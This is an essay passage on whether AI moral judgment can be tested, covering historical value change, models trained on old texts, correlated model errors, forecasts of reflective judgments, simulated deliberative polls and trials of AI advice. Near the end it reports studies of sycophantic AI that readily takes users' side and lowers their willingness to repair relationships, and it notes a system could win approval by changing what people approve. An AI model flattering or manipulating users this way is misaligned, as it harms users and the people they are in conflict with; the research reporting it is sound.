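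In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev published an analysis of the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. They used answers from 76 countries up to 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart. The gap grew most on values related to tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. In the early surveys, for instance, Australians and Pakistanis gave fairly similar answers about whether children should learn obedience, but Australians have since come to value it less and Pakistanis more.

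Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period, and neighbouring countries became more alike. This is roughly what we would expect if wealth and imitation shape values. It doesn't refute Huemer, because the trend he describes runs over centuries. A new view may also well spread through some countries before others adopt it, so that opinion diverges for a while and then converges. But if the theory is compatible with forty years of divergence, its defenders should say how long divergence would have to last to count against it.

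Pontus Strimling and colleagues had more success at predicting change within one country. In a 2019 study they asked people which kinds of argument supported each side of a moral issue, and then reasoned as follows:

1. Liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm and fairness. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity mostly persuade conservatives.
2. A position with better harm and fairness arguments than its rival can therefore win converts from both groups.
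3. Such positions should gain support over time, and the bigger their advantage, the faster they should gain it.

The researchers compared these predictions with 44 years of American polling on 74 issues and found them highly accurate. Support for gay rights grew quickly, for instance, while opinion on abortion, where both sides can appeal to harm, changed much less. One weakness is that the people who matched arguments to positions had lived through much of the change, and may have found it easier to think of the winning side's arguments.

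Even a perfect forecast of moral opinion wouldn't show that the new opinions are better. Linguists can forecast changes in English verbs. In 2007 Erez Lieberman and colleagues found that an irregular verb used a hundred times less often than another becomes regular about ten times as fast. "Helped" replaced "holp" without being a more accurate word. Unlike verb forms, moral opinions change partly because of arguments, which is encouraging. But Strimling's model would give the same forecasts whether harm and fairness were all that mattered or people were gradually forgetting the importance of loyalty.

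### Training a machine on old books

Shulman's test of predicting quantum mechanics from the data available in 1900 has an equivalent for ethics. Researchers could train a system on texts from before 1700, ask it about slavery, religious toleration and the rights of women, and see whether its answers match later views.

The closest thing to this so far is ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024. It contains text from nine centuries, starting with the thirteenth, and 18 language models adapted to write like people of particular centuries. Researchers can use these models as stand-ins for people of the time to test whether an AI system keeps up with changing values, whether it can predict the next change, and what happens when the system and the simulated people influence each other. Qiu and colleagues wanted to keep AI from entrenching today's moral mistakes, a sensible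 concern when more than a billion people consult AI systems.

ProgressGym's models can't cleanly test moral foresight, because the researchers made them by further training Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text. That text includes many condemnations of slavery, so a model later trained on medieval texts may seem to predict abolition when it is only reproducing views from Llama 3's original training data.

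In late 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich described models that avoid this problem. They trained the models from scratch on old text, ending in 1913 for the earliest version. But there isn't much old text. They used about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), less than a hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3, and the resulting models are small. If one of them repeats the prejudices of 1913, the reason could be that the moral truth was hard to work out from the writing of the time, or only that the model doesn't reason very well. The researchers built the models for studying history and didn't set out to test whether the models could make better moral judgments than the people who wrote the training text.

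Anyone who wanted to test that would have trouble choosing the questions. Old books contain many minority opinions, a few of which later became popular. Four settlers in Pennsylvania signed a protest against slavery in 1688, so the idea would already be available to a model trained on texts up to 1700. The model would have to distinguish the settlers, who were right, from the many other dissenters who weren't. A fair test would also include reforms that seemed likely to spread but later collapsed. In 1910 many educated, progressive people supported eugenics, and a model that extended the trends of the time might have predicted universal support for it.

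The researchers' choice of question would also matter. A system could answer "What will people think in 2026?" perfectly by forecasting opinion, without making any moral judgment. The researchers could instead ask for a moral judgment with "Is this right?", but they would still grade the answer against what people think in 2026.

This makes the test circular. It treats present opinion as correct, so, as with a panel of experts, a perfect judge would lose marks wherever present opinion is wrong. The marks also depend on when someone runs the test. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a law allowing forced sterilisation by eight votes to one. An American testing a model that year, trained on texts from before 1850, might have marked it down for lack of foresight if its answers opposed forced sterilisation.

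The test could still be worth running on questions where hardly anyone now doubts the answer. If a system trained on no modern text concluded that slavery was wrong and gave good reasons, even though nearly everything it had read took slavery for granted, it would have shown that it could correct its sources on at least one important question. People would then have some reason to listen when a similar system, trained on present-day text, objected to something they take for granted. But there have been few such reversals, perhaps a couple of dozen, and if Hopster is right about how they influenced each other, they amount to even fewer independent results. Distinguishing a moderately good judge from random guessing takes far more, roughly 200.

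### When AI systems agree with each other

There has been only one lasting movement against slavery, but developers can build as many AI systems as they like. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several very different methods to build systems that are good at philosophy, and trusting the answers they agree on. If the systems are all finding the truth, they should reach the same answers.

Language models might also converge because their training is similar. Developers train them on overlapping collections of web pages and books, and sometimes on one another's output, then adjust them using human ratings and written principles that have a lot in common. Bentham's Bulldog observes that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad, and expects future ones to pick up many human intuitions from their training data. This makes the models more sensible but their agreement less informative.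 If five models tell the woman to keep her promise to her friend, their answers may all reflect the same training data and give her little more evidence than one answer would.

Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure this kind of dependence. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. Better models might therefore agree more often without their agreement becoming better evidence.

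Physics has a well-known example of agreement that counted as evidence. In 1913 Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen ways to estimate the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, based on phenomena such as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates were close to one another. There was no reason to expect an error in the theory of the sky's colour to match an error in a measurement of radioactivity, so the agreement was very hard to explain unless molecules existed.

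For AI systems, a comparable test of moral judgment might go like this:

1. Researchers train several systems from scratch on texts with as little shared history as possible, such as classical Chinese writing and medieval Latin writing.
2. They record each system's first verdicts on a set of moral questions and keep those on which the systems disagree.
3. They give all the systems the same facts and let each one reason without seeing the others' answers.
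4. They check whether the verdicts move closer together.
5. They repeat the experiment after planting the same moral mistake in every system's training texts, such as the idea that left-handed people's suffering counts for less.

If the systems started with different moral views and converged, shared reading would be a much less likely explanation for their agreement than it is for today's models. The last step would show whether reasoning tends to remove a shared error or preserve it, although researchers could only plant mistakes they already recognise.

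The Chinese and Latin authors were all human, with the same evolved tendencies to favour their children, their allies and their own species. Dale and Saad note that some philosophers regard the preference for one's own species as a bias that evolution explains but doesn't justify. Using separate libraries wouldn't remove such a bias. An AI system might recognise and reject it, and Dale and Saad expect that debunking arguments could lead some systems to change their values. Developers would then have to judge whether the change was a correction or a new error.

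Researchers could train systems without any human writing, perhaps by letting simulated agents live and trade with each other. If agents in many separate simulations came to keep their promises, they could not have copied the idea from people or inherited it from apes. But groups whose members keep promises cooperate better, as Hopster's account would predict, and this would explain the agents' agreement whether or not breaking a promise is wrong.

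## Predicting what people would judge after reflection

A person can change their moral views in a month, much faster than a society, which can take centuries. Suppose the woman who broke her promise to her friend agrees to think it over for a month. The program predicts that she will still believe she was right, and the ethicists predict that she will decide she was wrong. At the end of the month, one side will have made a false prediction.

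It is less clear what the losing side should concede. It was wrong about her opinion, but that only bears on whether she should have kept the promise if people's considered opinions have some connection with moral truth.

### Why a considered view might count

A *reflective judgment* is what a person would conclude after more information, time, argument and thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, closely linked it to moral truth in a series of blog posts in 2008. On this view, the word "right" names a particular, complicated calculation that takes account of happiness, freedom, fairness and much else. People know only part of it, much as someone can know what a prime number is without knowing whether 1,000,003 is one. When people reflect, they work out a little more of the answer.

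The calculation is also fixed. If a drug made everyone approve of murder, murder would still be wrong, because "wrong" refers to the calculation people were doing before they took the drug. This matters for AI because a system with the goal of doing whatever people approve of could succeed by changing what they approve of. Similarly, a calculator designed to predict its own display would be correct whatever it displayed. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

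In Roderick Firth's 1952 version of *ideal-observer theory*, an act is right if an imaginary observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how the act affects everyone, and is impartial, calm and consistent. No real person meets this standard, but people get a bit closer to it when they learn more about a case and calm down.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, AI systems should find them easier to discover, because claims about what people would value in other circumstances are verifiable. That seems right for circumstances researchers can create, such as a month of careful thought, but nobody can create Firth's ideal observer to check what it would value.

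For a moral realist, a reflective judgment is only a proxy for the truth, but it may be a good one. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that people already treat it as a good one. Before an important moral decision, they gather facts, consider similar cases, look for their own biases and talk to people they respect. They would have no reason to do this unless they expected it to make them more reliable. Afterwards they can often name something they had missed. Lohmar concludes that your future self, once prepared in this way, is a better judge of the question than you are now. Lohmar also argues that moral philosophers have the same advantages over the average person, and several more.

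If Lohmar is right about future selves, you would have a reason today to take advice from a machine that could reliably predict your considered view, even if you couldn't follow its arguments. This avoids part of McGrath's problem, because you would be assessing the machine against a judgment you already have reason to prefer to your current one.

People may be too ready to think that reflection improves their judgment. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that people prefer deliberation to intuition, and that the preference shrinks only slightly when they get information about accuracy. Two versions of ChatGPT showed the same pattern.

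### Predicting first reactions

Most research in this area is on people's first reactions, because they are quick to collect. An online volunteer can rate dozens of scenarios in ten minutes, but might give only one answer after a month of reflection.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest attempts to predict people's moral judgments. The researchers trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans working online. Delphi handled some changes of context well, calling it wrong to kill a bear, okay to kill a bear to save a child, and wrong to kill a bear to please a child. On situations it had not seen, it matched the workers' judgments 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4.

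Part of that lead probably came from exposure to this particular collection of answers. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent once the researchers gave it some examples. Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful.

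Jiang and colleagues trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls meant the considered judgments of reasonable, well-informed people, not quick answers from a crowd. He later added that people should revise their judgments and general principles in light of each other until the two fit together, which he called *reflective equilibrium*. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, Delphi does only the first part, finding patterns in judgments. It predicts the opinions a person would start from, including the prejudices that reflection might remove.

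In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model had seen similar wording in its training data. They changed a few words, or even one letter, in 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning greatly. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". They then collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

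The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns near the top of the scale.

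These were old models, and current ones would probably distinguish shaming from shaving. The reworded scenarios were also harder to rank, because people felt less strongly about most of them. But the result shows how little the original correlations meant. In the averages that Schröder and colleagues published, people rated each of the 30 original acts as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and 2.4. A program that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would have had a correlation of 0.99.

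Language models differ more from people on harder choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models 14 choices that people had made in an earlier study. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney but differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. The models usually agreed with most people that the kidney should go to a younger patient or a lighter drinker. They agreed with people less often about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer. In an interview with Fetzer for Penn State (*Who gets the kidney?*, 2026), Hosseini said that models tend to fixate on one factor where people balance several.

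Each model's choices also varied much less than choices varied between people. About 17 percent of human choices went against the human majority, while 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's choices went against its own majority. When flipping a coin was an option, people often chose it and models rarely did. Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models more likely to express indecision, though still not quite as people do.

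A model that chooses much more decisively than people do could still be good at predicting their choices. If 83 percent of people would choose patient A, a model that has to name one patient will match the most people by naming A every time. The researchers asked the models to choose a patient, not to estimate how many people would choose A. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the training which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation. Asking a model to forecast people's judgments is therefore better than asking it to imitate a person.

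### From quick answers to slow ones

An early attempt to predict slower judgments used questions of fact. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers how likely two kinds of statement were to be true. Some compared quantities, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were claims by American politicians, which volunteers could research online. Volunteers first answered within 15 or 30 seconds, then had two chances to revise their answer. They gave their final answer within about four minutes for the quantities and eight minutes for the politicians' claims.

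The researchers then tested how well various programs could predict the final answers. They measured the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower scores are better. Always predicting "50 percent" scored 0.138 on the quantities, and the best program scored 0.098. On the political claims, the improvement was smaller, from 0.137 to 0.123. Evans and colleagues say their data had serious limitations. The slow answers weren't very different from the fast ones, and differences between volunteers were hard to tell apart from noise. The programs usually didn't see the volunteer's quick answer to the question they were predicting, so the results don't show whether they could have done better than simply repeating that answer.

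Evans and colleagues included an imaginary forecaster who knew the correct answer to every question and predicted that each volunteer would give it with complete confidence. This forecaster scored 0.216 on the quantities and 0.242 on the political claims, much worse than always predicting 50 percent, because people were often unsure or wrong even after thinking. A machine that knew every moral truth would forecast people's moral views just as badly if it assumed that they would reach the truth too, so it would also have to predict their mistakes.

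### Simulated citizens

Political scientists have studied longer reflection with *deliberative polls*, which James Fishkin developed to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Researchers poll a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially, and participants learn a lot.

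Two studies from September 2026 tested whether language models could reproduce such changes. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 registered voters. They described each participant's age, party, income and other characteristics to a model and asked it to answer as that person, with and without the briefing materials. The table shows the average change in hostility towards supporters of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10. It also includes a baseline that always predicts no change.

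| | Change in hostility | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| Always predicting no change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

None of the models beat a prediction of "no change", and the one that came closest had hardly changed its answers. Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility still fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among real participants who heard arguments about politics. Some of the change in the models' answers therefore seems to come from putting any extra text before the question. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because the real participants talked to each other, while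 the simulated ones only read.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, did include discussion in their simulations. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Using survey records from the same poll, the researchers had each of six models play 498 respondents, who read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. Among members of the real panel who took a side, 59.3 percent favoured finishing the reactors before the final three-day session and 59.2 percent afterwards. In the simulated panels, final support was between 31 and 49 percent. Simulated citizens who never saw each other's arguments reached roughly the same views as those who did, which suggests that the debates had little effect.

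A forecast of no change here would have been off by a tenth of a percentage point for the panel as a whole, but it would have been wrong about many of its members. About 36 percent of the panel was undecided at the start and only about 3 percent at the end, so at least a third of the panel changed their answers, while the balance between the two sides stayed nearly the same.

When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, all six correctly answered that the real panel had recommended finishing the reactors. Some were recent models with "GPT-6" in their names, but the researchers had turned off their ability to reason at length before answering. In both studies, researchers had models impersonate people on political questions. Neither study shows how well a current model could predict a person's considered moral view if asked directly.

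### A fair test

A test of that ability could borrow from CASP, whose entrants predict protein structures before anyone publishes them:

1. Participants read a moral question, give an answer and say how sure they are.
2. The machine receives these answers, perhaps with some information about each participant, and gives a probability for each possible later answer. The researchers lock the forecasts away.
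3. Participants reflect for a month. They get the relevant facts and the best arguments from people on each side, and they discuss the question with others. They don't see the forecasts or consult any AI system.
4. A comparison group gets no materials or discussions and answers the same question again after a month.
5. The researchers score the forecasts against the final answers.

The participants must have no contact with the machine, because a persuasive system could lead them to the judgments it predicted. Preventing contact will get harder as more people talk through their problems with AI.

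The score also needs a baseline. If 70 percent of participants give the same answer at the end as at the beginning, a forecaster who always predicts "no change" is right 70 percent of the time without knowing anything about ethics or the participants. Forecasters can only show skill by identifying which participants are in the other 30 percent.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and 300 change their minds. The machine predicts that 200 particular people will change, and is right about 140 of them. It is also right about 640 of the 700 who don't change, so its total is 780 out of 1,000, or 78 percent. One way to express its skill is as a share of the improvement that was possible:

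skill = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.27

A company could truthfully advertise "78 percent accuracy at predicting considered moral judgments" even if its model had closed only about a quarter of the gap between the accuracy of always predicting "no change" and perfect accuracy.

The competition should also include human forecasters, who could be the participants themselves, their friends, or a few moral philosophers. If a participant's sister can predict what he will think in a month as well as the machine can, the machine isn't yet better than people at predicting his considered views.

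### How high a score can go

Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't score 100 percent, because people sometimes answer the same question differently for temporary reasons, such as being tired, feeling torn, or misreading a word. The highest score any predictor can reach is called the *noise ceiling*.

To estimate it, researchers ask the same people the same questions twice, with nothing important happening in between. The correlation between the two sets of answers is the *test–retest reliability*. Suppose each answer is the sum of a person's settled view and some random noise. Then

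reliability = variation in settled views / variation in answers

highest possible correlation = √reliability

The highest correlation a forecaster can reach with people's answers is the square root of the answers' reliability, because only one side of that comparison is noisy. Reliability is measured by comparing two sets of answers, which both contain noise, whereas a perfect forecaster would predict the settled views exactly. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is √0.64 = 0.8, so a machine with a correlation of 0.76 would have reached 95 percent of the maximum.

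Average ratings can be predicted much more accurately than one person's ratings, because individual quirks cancel out. If two people's ratings of a set of scenarios typically correlate at 0.5, the average ratings of two groups of 100 people will correlate at about 0.99. This is one reason Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's average ratings. That result is weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 could have predicted any particular person's ratings.

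In ten sessions over two weeks, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about who should get a kidney, changing only the order. On controversial cases, people changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 percent of the time.

The higher figure, if we treat it as the chance that two answers from the same person differ, is what we would expect if each answer had a one-in-ten chance of departing from the person's settled view, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Someone who knew every participant's settled view at the end of the month would then predict their answers correctly 90 percent of the time. The machine that scored 78 percent would have gained eight of the 20 points available above "no change", so its skill would be 0.4 instead of 0.27.

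Researchers could use the comparison group to estimate how many people had changed their minds. If 30 percent of answers differ after reflection and 18 percent would have differed anyway, the share of people whose settled view changed is about 19 percent. This is more than the 12-point difference because noise can also hide a real change. Without the comparison group, a researcher would overestimate the effect of reflection by more than half.

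With enough data, researchers can also use machine learning to find out how much of people's judgment is predictable. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) did this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million decisions from visitors about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Any simple theory of these decisions will make many wrong predictions, but most of the errors may be noise. The researchers therefore trained a large machine-learning model on the data and compared the theory with the model's predictions instead of the raw decisions. Where the two differed, the theory had probably missed something real. The researchers found three subtle patterns and confirmed them in new experiments.

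### Where reflection leads

A person's judgment after a month of reflection may depend on how they reached it, so they may not have the single reflective judgment assumed so far. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which two dilemmas are presented affects even philosophers' judgments, and the order of arguments could have a similar effect. Suppose half the participants in the promise case first read about the friend who was counting on help, and the other half first read about the brother who had lost his job. If 65 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other decide that the promise should have been kept, at least a fifth of people have no single considered view on the question.

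People's conclusions also depend on whom they talk to while reflecting. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), deliberation sometimes increases disagreement and sometimes reduces it, and like-minded people who deliberate together tend to become more extreme. The woman might reach one conclusion after talking to her brother's friends for a month and the opposite one after a month of talking to the friend she let down.

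Researchers can at least measure this by assigning the order and the company at random. If participants reach the same judgement in every condition, that would be good evidence that they have a stable considered view. If they don't, a skilled forecaster could predict the judgement reached in each condition, but this wouldn't show which judgement to accept. In the 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that these may lead to different values, and that nothing may settle which is authoritative, so people may at some point simply have to choose.

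Reflection can also lead people to rationalise. Someone who wants to be excused can spend a month collecting excuses, and will probably feel better informed at the end of it. The test gives as much credit for predicting rationalisation as for predicting insight. A slaveholder in 1700 who thought carefully about slavery for a month would most likely have gone on defending it, and a machine that predicted otherwise would then have been marked wrong.

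One remedy is to count only reflection that meets certain standards. Some are fairly uncontroversial, such as requiring participants to state the facts correctly and explain the other side's argument in terms that side accepts. These wouldn't have excluded the slaveholder, who could have described conditions on slave ships accurately. A stricter standard, such as giving equal weight to everyone's interests, would have excluded most slaveholders, but only because it builds in a moral principle that they rejected.

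### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that all such efforts to score a system's ethics must fail. A benchmark is a set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine, which some researchers have treated as a source of correct answers for driverless cars. The argument goes roughly like this:

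1. A benchmark for ethics needs an answer key that says which decisions are morally correct.
2. Researchers usually take the cases from moral dilemmas. Philosophers designed these to bring out conflicts between theories, so there is no agreed answer. A utilitarian would both pull the lever to divert the trolley and push the person off the footbridge, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push.
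3. A researcher who puts the majority's choice in the answer key assumes that there is an objective moral truth and that the key records it. Researchers aren't entitled to assume this.
4. Even if they were, the range of situations that systems meet in the real world would still defeat the attempt.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because it forces researchers to say which values they mean and whose they are.

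The warning about answer keys is a good one. If a car copied the majority of visitors to a website, we could conclude only that it would be popular with those visitors. But the third step looks too strong, because moral realists aren't the only people who think that moral questions have correct answers. On Firth's theory, or a constructivist one, the answer depends on what suitably placed people would conclude, so evidence about what people conclude in better conditions is directly relevant. The fourth step raises a problem for benchmarks in general. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents didn't cover the strange positions in which amateurs could beat it. That was a reason to keep looking for new weaknesses, but the record still showed that KataGo was very strong.

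The month-long test also avoids most of the objection, because its answer key contains only what particular people said at the end of the month. A Kantian and a utilitarian could agree on every score. The test is close to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend, since the researchers would have to report whose considered views the machine had predicted. The dispute returns if somebody says a high score measures how ethical the machine is. To defend that claim, they would need to argue for something like Yudkowsky's or Firth's theory, or show that these participants' reflection tends towards the truth.

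### Reflection that nobody can carry out

Those theories identify moral truth with the result of a completed calculation or the judgment of an observer who knows everything, not with what people think after a month. No participant can supply that answer, so no one can score a forecast of it.

Researchers could test whether the machine's forecasts stay accurate over longer and longer periods. If it can forecast people's views a week, a month and a year ahead about equally well, that is some reason to trust its ten-year forecasts. Researchers could also check whether people's views settle. If 20 percent of participants really change their minds in the first month, 5 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, most of them may be close to the views they would keep. But views can also settle because people have run out of new arguments or experiences, and one they haven't encountered might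 still change their minds.

John Newton publicly condemned the slave trade more than thirty years after he stopped captaining slave ships. A forecaster who predicted each year that Newton would think the same a year later would probably have been right for most of that time. The forecaster would then have had an excellent record but no warning that Newton was about to join the abolitionists.

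## Judging moral advice by its results

Nobody can finish reflecting, but people do find out what happens after they take advice. McGrath argued that ethics has nothing like the rain that shows whether a weather app was right. The philosopher Amber Riaz replied in the *Journal of Ethics* in 2021 that it does, because advice changes people's lives. Riaz's check works roughly like this:

1. Someone acts on an adviser's moral advice.
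2. Their life then gets better or worse, while nothing else important in it changes.
3. People who know the situation, and have ordinary ideas about how lives go, infer that the advice was right or wrong.
4. If an adviser's advice turns out right in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

Suppose a man hasn't spoken to his sister for three years. An adviser tells him to apologise first, even though the man thinks the quarrel was half her fault. He apologises, and by the summer their children are playing together. His neighbours can see that this is an improvement without a theory of forgiveness.

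Riaz accepts that the third step takes some moral judgment, but thinks this judgment is too elementary to make the expert unnecessary. If Riaz is right, that answers the credentials problem, because people could grade advice they couldn't have worked out themselves. Riaz adds that McGrath has hard cases in mind, and that nobody has shown why a check must work on those. An adviser could earn trust on easier cases, although people would then have to assume that the skill carries over to hard ones.

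Riaz's examples come from a close-knit, fairly traditional community where people know each other's business. A company that runs a chatbot may see the conversation about the sister but not what happened over the following summer. To find out, someone has to ask.

### Advice from a coin

The second step is hard to establish for one person. People tend to ask for advice when things are going badly, and bad patches often end by themselves, so the sister might have been about to ring anyway.

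A good result can make advice look well informed even when it was random. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes an experiment on a website where people who were stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin. They made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Heads stood for making a change, and people who got heads were about 25 percent more likely to report making one than those who got tails. Among people with important decisions, those who got heads were happier on average six months later.

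Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. The volunteers were far from typical, many didn't answer the later surveys, and self-reported happiness is only a proxy for how well someone's life is going. But if the finding is right, an adviser who told every hesitant visitor to go ahead would have built a good record by following one rule of thumb. Under Riaz's fourth step, this adviser would count as having moral knowledge.

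The experiment also suggests a better version of the second step. People got heads or tails purely by chance, so illnesses, windfalls and reconciliations should have been about equally common in both groups. Researchers who assign advice at random therefore don't need to rule out other changes in each person's life.

### Following people after an AI's advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran a trial of this kind, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, and each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most of them were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss their hobbies. In the advice groups, the researchers also varied how cautious and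 how practical the model's instructions were, and whether it had personal information about the participant. About 95 percent of participants returned two to three weeks later to report on their well-being and whether they had followed any advice.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice. The model also gave the hobby group suggestions, and 59.5 percent of that group said they had followed them. People weren't noticeably more careful when more was at stake, and over 60 percent followed even high-stakes advice.

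The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies is probably small. People whose model had personal information did slightly better than others in the advice groups, but no better than the hobby group.

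Without the hobby group, the advice would have seemed to work. At the follow-up, people who had followed it had improved by 0.11 more than people who hadn't, but the gap in the hobby group was larger, at 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. These people may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Anyone who applied Riaz's check to each follower would have found many apparent successes.

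The trial has limits as a test of moral advice. It covered one conversation with one model, which has since been replaced, and many of the problems probably raised no moral question. No group consulted a wise friend instead, so the trial can't show whether the model was a better or worse adviser than a person. Advice can also be morally right without making the person who takes it happier.

Longer studies haven't filled the gap. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month had very slightly worse emotional health afterwards than people who discussed politics with one. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested moral advice, but measured whether it changed people's judgments, not what happened afterwards. *Tailored to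 you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial of relationship advice, notes that effects outside the conversation remain "largely unexamined".

### The other person in the quarrel

All these researchers questioned the people who took the advice. Levitt also surveyed friends or relatives some volunteers had named, but he asked them about the volunteer. If a man left his partner after a coin toss, he could report that he was happier, and his sister could confirm it, without anyone asking the partner.

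Advice that pleases one person can hurt another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. One version was sycophantic and readily took the user's side. People who talked to it became about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and trusted it more, though the other person in the conflict would probably have rated the advice differently. The researchers measured intentions and didn't check who later apologised.

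Even the user's own verdict can change with time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a sycophantic model felt better after their conversations than those assigned to a neutral one, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that asked for a rating at the end of each conversation would have preferred the sycophantic model despite this worse result.

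### Reporting a colleague's fraud

Researchers could reply that they should ask everyone affected. Suppose Dana, a bookkeeper at a heating firm, discovers that a colleague has been charging elderly customers for repairs he never made. An adviser tells her to report him, and she does. The firm dismisses him and refunds a total of £24,000 to 60 customers. Dana's other colleagues stop speaking to her, and she leaves for a job that pays £3,000 a year less. A year later she is sleeping badly and wishes she had kept quiet.

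If the researchers ask only Dana, they will conclude that the advice failed and that an adviser who had told her to say nothing would have done better. Riaz recognises that what is morally good and what is good for the person often differ. So the researchers have to look beyond Dana's life and find some way to compare her losses with the customers' gains. The adviser's case for reporting the fraud contains several claims, and the researchers can check only some of them by looking at outcomes.

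| The adviser's claim | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The colleague really is charging for work he didn't do | An audit |
| Reporting him will stop it | The firm's later bills |
| The customers will get their money back | Their bank statements |
| Dana will keep her job | What happens to Dana |
| The customers' losses matter more than the cost to Dana | A moral standard |
| Dana owes it to them to speak up, even if the firm does nothing | A moral standard |

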